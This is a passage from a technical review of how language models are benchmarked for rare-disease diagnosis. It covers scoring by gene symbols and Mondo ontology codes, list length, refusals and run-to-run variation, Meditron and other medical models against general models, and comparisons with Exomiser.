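The confirmed diagnosis can itself be ambiguous. One patient's entry lists both "hypogonadotropic hypogonadism 2", a hormone disorder, and "osteoglophonic dysplasia", a skeletal disorder. Both involve the gene *FGFR1*. A judge could accept either name as correct, even though a doctor would not confuse the two conditions. Another patient's entry lists five diseases, including optic atrophy 1 and a form of glaucoma.

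### Gene symbols

Every human gene has an official symbol, so a script can check a list of genes without interpreting prose. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked five language models for genes instead of diseases. Their script also recognised older symbols and aliases. They checked its output by hand for 250 randomly chosen experiments and found no errors.

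The test set had 276 patients whose causal genes were known. GPT-4, the best of the five models, named the right gene among its first 10 for 13.9% of patients and among its first 50 for 17.0%. Reese and colleagues give the top-10 result as 13.9%, 11.7% and 12.1% in different places. The 13.9% is GPT-4's result with the most detailed prompt, and the 12.1% is an average over all the models and settings that Kim and colleagues tried, excluding incomplete answers.

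These percentages are not comparable with scores for disease names, because genes and diseases do not correspond one to one. OMIM links the gene *LMNA* to 11 diseases. Different faults in its proteins can damage the heart, waste the muscles or cause progeria, which resembles premature ageing in children. A model that suspected a muscle disease in a child with progeria, and therefore named *LMNA*, would be marked correct.

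The gene rule can also be too strict. Bardet-Biedl syndrome, which affects the eyes, kidneys and weight, can result from a fault in any of at least 22 genes. A model might recognise the syndrome and still be unable to tell from the symptoms which gene is responsible. If the 22 genes were equally common causes, a single guess would be right 1 time in 22, and ten different guesses would include the right gene 10 times in 22.

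Models also produce gene symbols that don't exist. Kim and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 start with *OPA1*, a real gene, and continue the numbering up to "OPA50". Their script ignored nonexistent symbols and counted repeated ones once. Scoring gene lists this way suits a laboratory deciding which genes to examine, but it poorly measures whether a model identified the patient's disease.

### Grounding in a disease ontology

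Reese and colleagues, and later Chimirri and colleagues, converted each written name to a code in the Mondo ontology. For the patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, the procedure used by Reese and colleagues works like this:

1. A program looks for an exact match between the written name and a Mondo label or synonym. "Geleophysic dysplasia" matches MONDO:0000127.
2. If there is no exact match, a second program finds the most similar Mondo entry. It accepts the entry only if the similarity is above a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment.
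3. The scoring program compares the resulting code with the confirmed diagnosis. The patient's file has the OMIM code 614185, which Mondo lists as equivalent to MONDO:0013612, so either code would count as correct.
4. If the codes differ, the program checks whether the confirmed diagnosis is a close descendant of the answer in Mondo's hierarchy. Geleophysic dysplasia 2 is directly below geleophysic dysplasia, so the third answer on the list is correct.

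The second step is the most likely to introduce errors. DeepRare uses a similar step to look up diseases. A small language model turns each name into a list of numbers, and the program measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A value of 1 means exactly the same direction, and DeepRare discards any name whose best match is below 0.8. A threshold that is too high rejects correct answers in unusual wording, while one that is too low can match names that look alike but mean different things, such as hyperkalaemic and hypokalaemic periodic paralysis, in which attacks of weakness accompany high and low potassium respectively.

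Reese and colleagues matched 94.0% of the names to a Mondo term. The other 6.0% could not count as correct, even if they were right. This disadvantages only the language models, since Exomiser's answers are already codes. But it's unlikely to be the reason Exomiser did better, because Exomiser led the best model by about 12 percentage points. If 6% of a model's first answers had no match, its top-1 accuracy could be at most 6 points too low, and only if every unmatched name was right.

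Chimirri and colleagues reported failure rates between 1.6% and 16.0%, depending on the language and model. All the rates above 6.2% came from Meditron3-70B with Japanese or Chinese prompts, because it sometimes did not answer in English as instructed. A correct diagnosis written in Japanese could therefore count as a miss. Meditron3-70B still had its highest top-1 accuracy in these two languages, and its true accuracy in them may be higher.

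They also tested whether requiring English answers affected GPT-4o. For 100 cases each in Italian, German and Spanish, they let it answer in the language of the prompt and scored the results by hand. They found no consistent difference.

Grounding still requires human judgement, because people choose the threshold, build the hierarchy and decide how close a descendant must be. The advantage is that they make these choices once, before scoring, and a program then applies them to every answer in the same way.

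### Who gains from credit for broader answers

Language models gain most directly from the fourth step, because they usually give the clinical name of a disease without a subtype number. Without it, "geleophysic dysplasia" would be marked wrong for all three subtypes, which would be unreasonable in a test without genetic data if the subtypes look the same in the clinic. Giving credit is harder to justify where the subtypes look different, because a good diagnostician could have been more specific.

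Exomiser usually names disease subtypes, and Reese and colleagues describe the scoring of subtypes in two ways. Their overview treats all genetic forms of Bardet-Biedl syndrome as equivalent, but their scoring rule accepts only the confirmed disease, an equivalent entry or a broader term. Suppose a patient has geleophysic dysplasia 2, and Exomiser ranks geleophysic dysplasia 1 first and geleophysic dysplasia 2 second. The right answer is in first place under the overview's description but in second under the scoring rule. If the scoring followed the stricter rule, Exomiser's top-1 score is too low, so this ambiguity cannot explain its lead over the language models. Chimirri and colleagues are clearer, treating Loeys-Dietz syndrome and all six of its genetic forms as the same answer.

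Subtypes listed separately can also take up several places on a ranked list. A program that lists ten forms of Bardet-Biedl syndrome fills a top-ten list with one clinical diagnosis, whereas a language model can cover them all with a single name. Merging the subtypes into one entry before counting positions would make the two lists comparable.

Credit for broader terms also needs a limit. "Skeletal dysplasia" is a broader term for geleophysic dysplasia 2, but it covers hundreds of conditions and would hardly help a doctor choose a test. "Genetic disease" would be correct for every patient in the test set. Reese and colleagues restrict the credit to "close" descendants but don't specify how many levels count as close, which makes the rule harder for another group to reproduce.

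### List length

The language models that Chimirri and colleagues tested gave about 5.5 diseases per list, while Exomiser always gives ten. Suppose a model and Exomiser both place the correct disease in the first five for 40% of patients, and the model's list ends there. If Exomiser's next five places contain the correct disease for another 8%, its top-10 accuracy is 48% and the model's is 40%, even though they were equally accurate over the first five places.

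In the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, Exomiser's lead over the best language model grew from 12 percentage points for top-1 to 22 for top-10. Short lists from the language model may explain part of the increase, but they cannot explain the top-1 difference, because even a list with one diagnosis has a first-ranked answer.

When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 50 genes instead of 10, its accuracy rose by only about three points. They concluded that a model may either name the right gene early or not at all. GPT-4 also completed fewer of the longer requests, 90% compared with 99% of the requests for 10 genes.

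Combining several runs also lengthens a list. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, GPT-4 produced an average of 15 different diagnoses per case over four runs, and 68% of the combined lists contained the correct one. GPT-3.5 produced 30 per case, but only 48% of its combined lists contained the correct diagnosis. Extra answers help only if they are plausible, but a combined list should still not be compared with a list from a single run.

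Zhao and colleagues avoided much of the problem by scoring five answers from each tool. Another solution is to cut Exomiser's list for each patient to the number of names the language model gave.

### Refusals and repeated runs

Language models sometimes give no diagnosis, and excluding those cases from the percentages, as Chimirri and colleagues did, can distort a comparison. GPT-4o put the correct disease first in 978 cases with English prompts and 978 with Turkish prompts, but it gave no diagnosis in one case with English prompts and 108 with Turkish. Excluding those cases gives scores of 19.9% for English and 20.3% for Turkish, whereas both are 19.9% if every case is counted.

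Kim and colleagues reported accuracy for completed answers only and also with incomplete answers counted as wrong, which lets readers see how much of a low score comes from missing answers. The choice mattered far more for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 completed only 23% of its tasks with the simplest prompt and 94% with the most detailed one. Its top-50 accuracy, with incomplete answers counted as wrong, rose from 2.4% to 15.3%, probably mostly because it answered more often.

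A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Most models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Kim and colleagues set it to zero, which should make answers nearly repeatable, and ran each combination of patient, model and settings three times. Of the 10,671 combinations, 341 (3.2%) gave both right and wrong answers. This share is low partly because most combinations were wrong all three times. Among those with at least one correct answer, 27.5% also had at least one wrong answer, so a doctor who received the right gene once could not rely on getting it again.

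*Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* reports that models' gene rankings depended on the order of the input. A semantic similarity score does not depend on the order because it is an average. Companies can also change a hosted model, so a study should give the dated version it used. Chimirri and colleagues did so for GPT-4o, but they ran it at a temperature of 1, which allows individual answers to vary considerably.

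Much of this variation averages out over thousands of patients. A larger problem for small test sets is that their results depend on which patients happen to be included. If measured accuracy is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 78 patients, the median in the earlier studies, and about 1 point with the 5,213 patients in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues.

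### Comparing tools on the same patients

Giving both tools the same patients removes differences in how hard the cases are. It also allows a paired test. Reese and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the patients for whom one tool was right and the other wrong. For example, among 100 invented patients:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser right | 20 | 15 |
| Exomiser wrong | 4 | 61 |

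Exomiser's accuracy is 35% and the model's is 24%. Both were right or both were wrong for 81 patients, so the comparison depends on the other 19. Exomiser alone was right for 15 of these and the model alone for 4. If the tools were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

The table also shows how often the tools fail on different patients, which two overall percentages would not show. In this example, a doctor who used both tools would see the correct diagnosis ranked first on at least one list for 39 patients, four more than with Exomiser alone.

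A reader can check whether a published comparison is fair with four questions:

- Did every tool receive the same information? Ages, excluded findings and test results should all be available to both. If the software can return only genetic diseases, the prompt should tell the language model that the disease is genetic.
- Did the researchers score every tool at the same level of disease detail? They should say whether a parent term or a sibling subtype counts, and merge subtypes before counting positions if a clinical name is enough.
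- Did every tool have the same number of places to fill? If not, top-1 accuracy is the safest figure to compare. Refusals should stay in the total.
- Did the tools diagnose the same patients, and does the study report how many each tool alone got right?

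## Meditron and other medical models against general models

On the 5,213 patients in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, all four general models named the right disease more often than any of the three medical models, even though the medical models had extra training on medical text. The two groups also differ in size, age and how well they follow instructions. Separating the effect of medical training from these differences requires comparing a medical model with the general model it started from, which few studies have done.

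### How EPFL made Meditron-70B

EPFL started from Llama-2-70B, a general model that Meta released in 2023. The "70B" stands for 70 billion parameters, or weights. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, describe the next step, continued pretraining. The model went on learning to predict the next word, but now almost entirely in medical text. The whole corpus had 48.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which the team held back 1.4 billion to monitor progress. The rest came from four sources:

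| Source | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full research papers | 4.9 million | 40.7 billion |
| Abstracts of other papers | 15.7 million | 5.48 billion |
| General text | 494,000 | 420 million |
| Clinical guidelines | 41,000 | 107 million |

The team included the general text to help the model retain what it learned in earlier training. The guidelines come from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization, but make up only 0.2% of the training text, compared with 87% for research papers. The team removed tables and figures from the papers, which may matter for rare diseases because authors often list each patient's findings in a table. Reese and colleagues report that many of the cases in Phenopacket Store came from such tables.

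Training Meditron-70B took about two weeks on 128 graphics processors in September and October 2023. The result is a foundation model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o returns a numbered list of diagnoses on request because OpenAI trained it to do what users ask. Users may need to put worked examples in the prompt or train Meditron-70B further to get such a list reliably. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-70B-v1.0* lists differential diagnosis support as a possible use, but strongly recommends against professional medical use without comprehensive testing.

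Hernández Cano and colleagues tested the model on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Two come from medical exams in the United States and India, and a third is the medical part of a general knowledge test. The fourth, PubMedQA, has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. One of the exam questions asks which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes.

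With five worked examples in each prompt, Meditron-70B averaged 63.3% across the tests and Llama-2-70B averaged 60.8%. More than half of this 2.5-point lead came from PubMedQA, the test closest to Meditron's training text. Llama-2-70B's PubMedQA score also varied by about 7 points depending on which examples the prompt contained, so part of the lead may be chance. After the team trained both models on practice questions and took the majority answer from five attempts at each test question, Meditron-70B averaged 72.0% and Llama-2-70B 69.2%. None of these tests required a model to name a disease without answer options.

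### Meditron3-70B and its 2026 successor

Meditron3-70B is about the same size as Meditron-70B but has a newer base model. Chimirri and colleagues identify the base as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024 and had already trained to follow instructions. The developers' page, OpenMeditron's *Llama-3.1 Meditron-3[70B]*, lists the base as Llama-3.1-70B and describes the Meditron-3 models as not instruction-tuned. It is unclear how much instruction training the model started with.

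The new training data still included guidelines and papers. OpenMeditron added synthetic conversations about differential diagnosis, as well as multiple-choice questions enriched by a language model. Its page lists evaluation results as "coming soon", so the published evidence on Meditron3-70B comes from other groups.

OpenMeditron now directs users to a newer model, Apertus-70B-MeditronFO. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (*MeditronFO*, 2026) made it by training Apertus, a Swiss general model, on about 534,000 medical questions and answers. They gave five other general models the same training and compared each of the six trained models with its base model. They did not test these models on rare diseases, but their results help explain how medical training affects a model.

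### Choosing a diagnosis or writing one

*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) tested Meditron-70B with and without answer options on 3,562 case reports published in a medical journal between 2012 and 2020. Some of the patients had rare diseases, and others had unusual forms of common ones. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to remove the diagnosis and any later treatment from each report. When they checked 35 reports, 5 still named the diagnosis. After a second round of removal, they checked another 35 and found no mentions of it.

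To create wrong options, the researchers searched ICD-10-CM, the American catalogue of diagnosis codes, for the names most similar to the correct diagnosis. They skipped the closest match, which was probably the correct disease itself, and used the next three. In the free-text version, the models wrote a diagnosis without seeing any options. The researchers scored these answers with BERTScore F1, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1.

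| Model | Type | Multiple choice | Free text (BERTScore F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 87.9% | 0.764 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | General | 85.7% | 0.727 |
| Meditron-70B | Medical | 85.6% | 0.598 |
| MedLM-Large | Medical | 84.4% | 0.713 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 84.3% | 0.652 |
| Meditron-7B | Medical | 82.3% | 0.592 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 81.0% | 0.670 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | General | 80.1% | 0.507 |

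Meditron-70B was the best medical model on multiple choice, only 2.3 points behind GPT-4o. On free text, it scored lower than most of the others, including BioMistral (0.611), a medical model with a tenth of its parameters.

Multiple choice is easier because the model only has to recognise the correct disease among the options, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Some wrong options are also easy to dismiss. For a patient with Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that causes skin cancers, two of the three wrong options were "Kearns-Sayre syndrome, right eye" and "Goniosynechiae, right eye". The correct option came from the case report and the others from a catalogue of codes, so a model could sometimes pick out the correct one by its wording alone. GPT-4o chose correctly in 76.8% of cases even when it had only the first fifth of the report.

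For most of the models, including Meditron-70B, a program calculated how likely the model was to generate each of the four diagnoses in the multiple-choice test and took the most likely one as its answer. This method suits a model with no training in following instructions because the model does not have to write anything.

Meditron-70B's low free-text score is probably not due only to a lack of medical knowledge. Its answers had an average BERTScore of 0.60 against the correct diagnoses, while the wrong multiple-choice options averaged between 0.68 and 0.70, so it would have scored higher by copying a wrong option. Long, rambling answers or answers that never name a disease could score this low. The two small Llama models were one point apart on multiple choice but 16 points apart on free text, which also suggests that the way a model writes its answer strongly affects its free-text score.

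Meditron-70B's multiple-choice score may also be too high, because its training corpus probably contained many of these case reports with their diagnoses. The corpus included nearly five million openly available papers up to August 2023.

### GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B in ten languages

Chimirri and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B on the same 4,917 patient cases, which covered 360 genetic diseases. They wanted to know whether doctors get worse answers when they write in a language other than English, since about 43% of web pages are in English and only 1% are in Czech. The prompts in the nine other languages used expert translations of the HPO terms.

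In English, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first for 19.9% of patients, and Meditron3-70B did so for 15.4%. For top-10 accuracy, the figures were 31.2% and 23.2%. The table gives top-1 accuracy in every language, with refusals counted as wrong:

| Prompt language | GPT-4o | Meditron3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| English | 19.9% | 15.4% |
| Turkish | 19.9% | 13.6% |
| Spanish | 19.1% | 15.4% |
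| German | 19.1% | 15.3% |
| French | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Chinese | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| Czech | 17.9% | 13.4% |
| Italian | 17.3% | 15.6% |
| Japanese | 16.1% | 16.9% |

The published figures for GPT-4o, which exclude refusals, range from 16.9% to 20.6% across languages. Meditron3-70B never refused, so its range is 13.4% to 16.9% whether or not refusals are counted. The differences between languages are small but larger than chance would explain, and English is not consistently the best. Both models can evidently use knowledge learned mostly from English text to answer questions in other languages.

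GPT-4o's lead varied more. It was 6.3 points in Turkish and 1.7 in Italian, while Meditron3-70B was slightly ahead in Japanese. The two models tie in Japanese if GPT-4o's refusals are left out. Meditron3-70B did best in Japanese and Chinese, neither of which is among the eight languages that Meta officially supports for the base model.

Meditron3-70B's top-10 accuracy was highest in Dutch, at 28.0%, and lowest in English. Positions 4 to 10 added only 113 correct diagnoses in English, compared with 261 in Dutch. Shorter lists in English would produce this pattern, so the difference may have little to do with medical knowledge.

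The prompts were tidier than real clinic notes, which contain abbreviations and local phrasing that translated HPO terms do not. All ten languages are also well represented on the web, so the results may not apply to languages with much less training text.

### How much the prompt matters

In the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, Meditron3-70B did noticeably better than it did with Chimirri and colleagues:

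| | Reese and colleagues | Chimirri and colleagues, English |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,213 | 4,917 |
| Diseases | 378 | 360 |
| Average HPO terms per patient | 16 | 14 |
| Prompt for Meditron3-70B | Written for the model | Same as for GPT-4o |
| Top-1 accuracy | 19% | 15.4% |
| Top-3 accuracy | 28% | 20.9% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 31% | 23.2% |

Both groups took their patients from different versions of Phenopacket Store. Chimirri and colleagues kept only the patients whose HPO terms all had translations, which may have left them with less detailed cases. Reese and colleagues tried two prompts for Meditron3-70B, a standard one and one in the style its developers had used, and reported the better result. Chimirri and colleagues ran the model with a setting intended for multiple-choice questions, although the task was to write a list.

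GPT-4o's results suggest that harder cases were not the only reason for the difference. Its top-3 accuracy was 27.0% in Chimirri and colleagues' ten-language study and at most 31.2%, the best result of any language model, in Reese and colleagues' study. Harder cases therefore lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at most about 4 points, while Meditron3-70B's fell by 7. If the cases affected both models equally, at least 3 points of Meditron3-70B's loss came from something else, most likely the prompt or the settings. Those 3 points are half of GPT-4o's 6-point lead over Meditron3-70B in the ten-language study.

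Even with a better prompt of its own, Meditron3-70B scored below every general model that Reese and colleagues tested, and the older Meditron-70B scored lower still. When Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare against other tools, general models also beat medical ones. The medical model Baichuan-M1 reached high recall on only 2.5% of sparsely represented diseases.

### MedFound-176B's near-zero score

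MedFound-176B, the third medical model in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, ranked the correct disease first in 0.1% of cases, or about 5 patients, and in the top 10 in 0.25%. Picking at random from the 378 diseases in the test would get about 14 patients right on the first guess. MedFound-176B did not have that list, but a model that named diseases fitting the symptoms should still do better.

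MedFound-176B's 0.1% result is more likely due to a failure to follow the answer format than to a lack of medical knowledge. It is a foundation model, and the scoring program needs a list of disease names. Reese and colleagues do not give a cause, but they have published all the responses, so other researchers can check. MedFound's developers also made a version specifically for diagnosis, which was not available for testing. The result is therefore weak evidence about medical models in general.

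### Size and age

Chimirri and colleagues attribute much of Meditron3-70B's lower score to its size, since GPT-4o is probably far larger. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders cannot test this explanation directly. Size does help within a family of models. In CUPCase, increasing Llama3.1 from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its free-text score from 0.670 to 0.723. But a similar increase barely changed Meditron's free-text score (0.592 to 0.598), even though its multiple-choice accuracy rose by 3 points.

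The age of the base model probably matters too. Meditron3-70B, which has a newer base than Meditron-70B and is about the same size, did better on rare diseases. But the developers also changed the medical training data, so the newer base may not account for all of the improvement. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, note that the general model Llama-3-8B outscored Meditron-70B on a public leaderboard of medical questions. Llama-3-8B is newer and has about a ninth of the parameters.

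Researchers can study both effects by comparing general models of different sizes and ages. To find out whether medical training itself made a model worse, they need to compare the medical model with the base model it was trained from.

### Medical models against their own bases

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their general base models, including Meditron-70B with Llama-2-70B. They looked for the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits a medical model can put its base at a disadvantage. They also tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain.

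On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were better than their base models in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%. The rest were ties. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested seven medical models on questions about medical knowledge. They were better than their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. One possible reason is that the general models' original training already included much of the same medical text.

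After further training on the test's own practice questions, the medical models did beat their base models on medical knowledge, by an average of 1.6%, but they still had no advantage on clinical notes. This fits the idea that medical training mainly improves exam performance. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found something similar when they left out parts of their training data one at a time. Only removing the public question sets, which include exam questions, clearly lowered the scores.

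Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also measured whether medical training damages a model's ability to follow instructions. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They included MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma-3-27B, for comparison:

| Medical model | Medical multiple choice, base → medical | IFEval, base → medical |
|---|---|---|
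| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | 50.6% → 55.9% | 63.4% → 42.9% |
| Apertus-8B-MeditronFO | 46.5% → 49.8% | 70.1% → 38.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | 58.7% → 59.3% | 74.7% → 54.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B-MeditronFO | 52.1% → 57.0% | 69.3% → 71.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7% → 66.0% | 74.7% → 73.4% |

Apertus-70B gained 5 points on medical questions but lost 20 on following instructions. A model with a loss this large could have more medical knowledge than its base and still score worse at producing a ranked list of disease names. The last two rows show that the loss is avoidable. The size of the loss also depends on the style of the training answers. When a different language model wrote them, Apertus-70B's IFEval score after training was 49.7% instead of 42.9%.

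Answer format can also make medical training look better than it is. OLMo-2-32B's gain on medical questions shrank from 4.9 points to 1.7 when the researchers used a more lenient program to read the answers, because the strict program had often failed to find the base model's answer. EPFL (2026) announced that every MeditronFO model outperformed its base, but the gains on multiple choice were within the margin of error for three of the six. All six improved on HealthBench, a test with open-ended questions, partly by writing longer answers. After an adjustment for length, two scored below their bases.

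A loss of instruction-following ability cannot explain Meditron-70B's results, because its base model, Llama-2-70B, had not been trained to follow instructions. Such a loss may partly explain Meditron3-70B's results, if Chimirri and colleagues are right about its base model. Meditron3-70B sometimes did not answer in English when asked to, as one would expect if it had lost some of this ability.

CUPCase comes closest to testing a medical model against its base on open diagnosis. OpenBioLLM-70B scored lower than its base, Llama3-70B-Instruct, by 1.4 points on multiple choice and 0.075 on free text. OpenBioLLM-70B's free-text score needs checking, because the published results give the same score and standard deviation for another model, BioMedGPT. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored much higher on free text than Llama3-8B-Instruct (0.643 against 0.507), so the results are not consistent across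 the two model sizes.

Neither Reese and colleagues nor Chimirri and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so their results can't show whether medical training made Meditron3-70B better or worse at diagnosing rare diseases. Running the Llama model on the same patients, with an equally well-chosen prompt, would help settle the question. Meta has made it free to download, and Chimirri and colleagues needed only about 18 hours on two graphics processors to run Meditron3-70B.

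## Language models against Exomiser and similar software

In the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, Exomiser ranked the correct disease first for 35.5% of patients. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so for 23.6%. Several other studies found a smaller gap or better results from language models, but they used different patients, more complete input or other scoring rules.

The 5,213 patients came from version 0.1.14 of Phenopacket Store. Curators collected their cases from 726 publications, covering 378 diseases and 336 genes. Exomiser ran in phenotype-only mode. The four general models were o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the three medical models were Meditron-70B, Meditron3-70B and MedFound-176B. The two o1 models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

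| Tool | Version | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser 14.0.1 | June 2024 data | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B | July 2024 | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| MedFound-176B | November 2024 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

A doctor who read o1-preview's whole list would have found the correct disease about as often as one who read only Exomiser's first suggestion.

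The article gives exact scores in its text for only these four tools and shows the rest in a bar chart. According to the text, every general model beat Meditron3-70B and none beat o1-preview, so GPT-4o (August 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-mini (September 2024) had top-1 accuracies between 19% and 23.6%. Meditron-70B (December 2023) was below 19%. The general models therefore differed by less than 5 points, and the best of them was 12 points behind Exomiser.

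### Organ systems and number of findings

Exomiser also beat every model in each subgroup that Reese and colleagues examined. The subgroups were patients with abnormalities of the cardiovascular system (1,025 cases), the nervous system (447) and the immune system (3,500). The last two counts are probably swapped. As printed, they would mean that two-thirds of the patients had an immune abnormality and fewer than a tenth had a neurological one, but seizures and delayed development are among the most common findings in genetic disease. A swap would not change the conclusion, because Exomiser led in both groups on all three measures.

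For the number of HPO terms, the groups were:

| HPO terms | Patients |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 1,805 |
| 6 to 10 | 1,767 |
| 11 to 20 | 1,229 |
| 21 to 50 | 236 |

The group labels leave out patients with exactly five terms, and the groups add up to 176 fewer patients than the total. The groups are probably based only on findings that a patient had. Even if every patient were at the top of their group's range, the average would be about 12.2 terms. Reese and colleagues report an average of 16 for the whole set, so that figure must include findings that were ruled out.

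Exomiser was ahead even for patients with fewer than five terms, so it does not need an exhaustive description to beat these models. However, a curator chose those terms from a published paper, and a similarly short list from a busy clinic may be much less specific.

### Patients that only one tool got right

Reese and colleagues compared Exomiser with each model using McNemar's test, but the article does not say how often Exomiser and o1-preview were both right. Their scores correspond to about 1,851 and 1,230 correct first answers. If they shared 800 of these, an assumption made here for illustration, the patients would divide like this:

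| | o1-preview right | o1-preview wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser right | 800 | 1,051 |
| Exomiser wrong | 430 | 2,932 |

The test compares the 1,051 patients that Exomiser alone got right with the 430 that o1-preview alone got right:

χ² = (1,051 − 430)² / (1,051 + 430) ≈ 260

If the tools were equally accurate, this value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The conclusion does not depend on the assumed 800. The two counts always differ by 621, and even with no shared successes the value would be about 125, which would almost never happen by chance. Reese and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻²⁵ for each of the seven models.

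Such small p-values overstate the certainty, because the test treats all patients as independent. Each publication contributed about 7 patients on average, and each disease had about 14. A tool that recognises a disease will probably diagnose many patients with it correctly, so the benchmark's 5,213 patients provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated patients would. A 12-point lead would probably remain significant in a test that allowed for this, but the smaller differences between language models might not.

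In the example, at least one tool ranks the correct disease first for 2,281 patients, or 43.8%, about 8 percentage points more than Exomiser alone. The true figure could be as low as 35.5%, if Exomiser solved every case that o1-preview did, or as high as 59.1%, if the two tools never solved the same case.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between language models and Phenomizer, the 2009 semantic similarity program, in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, using 2,227 patients from a newer release of Phenopacket Store. When a case counted as solved if either tool ranked the correct disease first, accuracy was 10.3 points higher than with the better tool alone. A doctor could gain at most this much from the two first answers, because someone still has to decide which one to believe.

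### Input in the software's own vocabulary

The input format favoured Exomiser because curators had already described each patient in HPO terms, which Exomiser takes directly, while language models are trained mostly on ordinary prose. The prompts did include excluded findings and ages, which a basic similarity score does not use, but they left out anything that has no HPO term.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the HPO terms may be incomplete or inaccurate. They could not use the original descriptions because Phenopacket Store does not contain them. Many cases also came from tables, so there was no narrative to give to a model.

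Yang and colleagues tested language models on hospital records, where the models could read the full text. They also used RareBench, a public collection of about 1,200 patients described only by HPO terms. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of Exomiser and a leading general model on each set:

| Test cases | What the model read | General model | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,306 records from a hospital in Guangzhou | Full record | OpenAI o1: 48.7% | 5.7% |
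| 283 records from other hospitals | Full record | GPT-5: 57.8% | 4.6% |
| RareBench | HPO terms | GPT-5: 35.3% | 23.2% |

The large gap on hospital records does not show that the models are ten times better at diagnosis, partly because they had more information than Exomiser. The records were in Chinese, so Yang and colleagues had a language model translate them into English before other software extracted HPO terms for Exomiser, and either step could lose or distort a finding. The general models read the whole record, including results from scans, tissue samples and sometimes genetic tests, which can come close to identifying the disease. The two sets of records also cover only 75 and 21 diseases.

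The comparison is still useful for a hospital that has notes but nobody to code them. A language model would probably help much more there than Exomiser run on automatically extracted terms.

On RareBench, both kinds of tool had only HPO terms, and GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher than Exomiser. Meditron-70B and several other medical language models scored below Exomiser. In the benchmark by Reese and colleagues, Exomiser led o1-preview by 12 points.

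GPT-5 is newer than o1-preview, but the choice of patients probably matters too. More than half of RareBench comes from RAMEDIS, a set of 624 patients with 74 inherited metabolic diseases. In their fusion study, Jiang and colleagues ran Phenomizer and eight open models on these patients. Phenomizer ranked the correct disease first for 15.5%, and seven of the eight models did better. The best, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, reached 46.0%, but only 10.6% on Phenopacket Store.

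The comparison also depends on the choice of software. Chen and colleagues ran four phenotype-based programs on RareBench: Exomiser, LIRICAL, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a top-5 accuracy of 55.0%, higher than all four programs. But LIRICAL had the highest top-1 accuracy of any tool in the study, including the language models. Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-5, and Yang and colleagues did not test LIRICAL, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 or LIRICAL would do better on RareBench.

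In Zhao and colleagues' tests of DeepRare, standalone language models also outperformed two phenotype-based tools, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, when given only phenotype terms. The best standalone model had a top-1 accuracy of 33.39%. This does not contradict Reese and colleagues' result, because the phenotype-only comparison did not include Exomiser.

### Prompts, authors and independent runs

Reese and colleagues did not train the models for the task or tune the prompts systematically, and they say that doing so might improve the results. They tried a second prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the three medical models, including Meditron-70B, and reported the better result for each. They tested the three OpenAI models, including the best model in the benchmark, with only the standard prompt, so these models did not have that advantage.

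A better prompt might have raised o1-preview's score, but by how much is unknown. Meditron3-70B's results in two studies suggest that the prompt and settings can change a score by at least 3 points. A gain of that size would close about a quarter of o1-preview's gap with Exomiser.

Several of the study's authors also help develop Exomiser, the winning software, as well as the vocabulary used for the input and the disease hierarchy used for scoring. This is a concern even if they had no intention to favour Exomiser, because developers know their own tool better than its competitors. Reese and colleagues scored the responses automatically to avoid subjective judgements, and they published the cases, prompts and responses so other groups can check the work.

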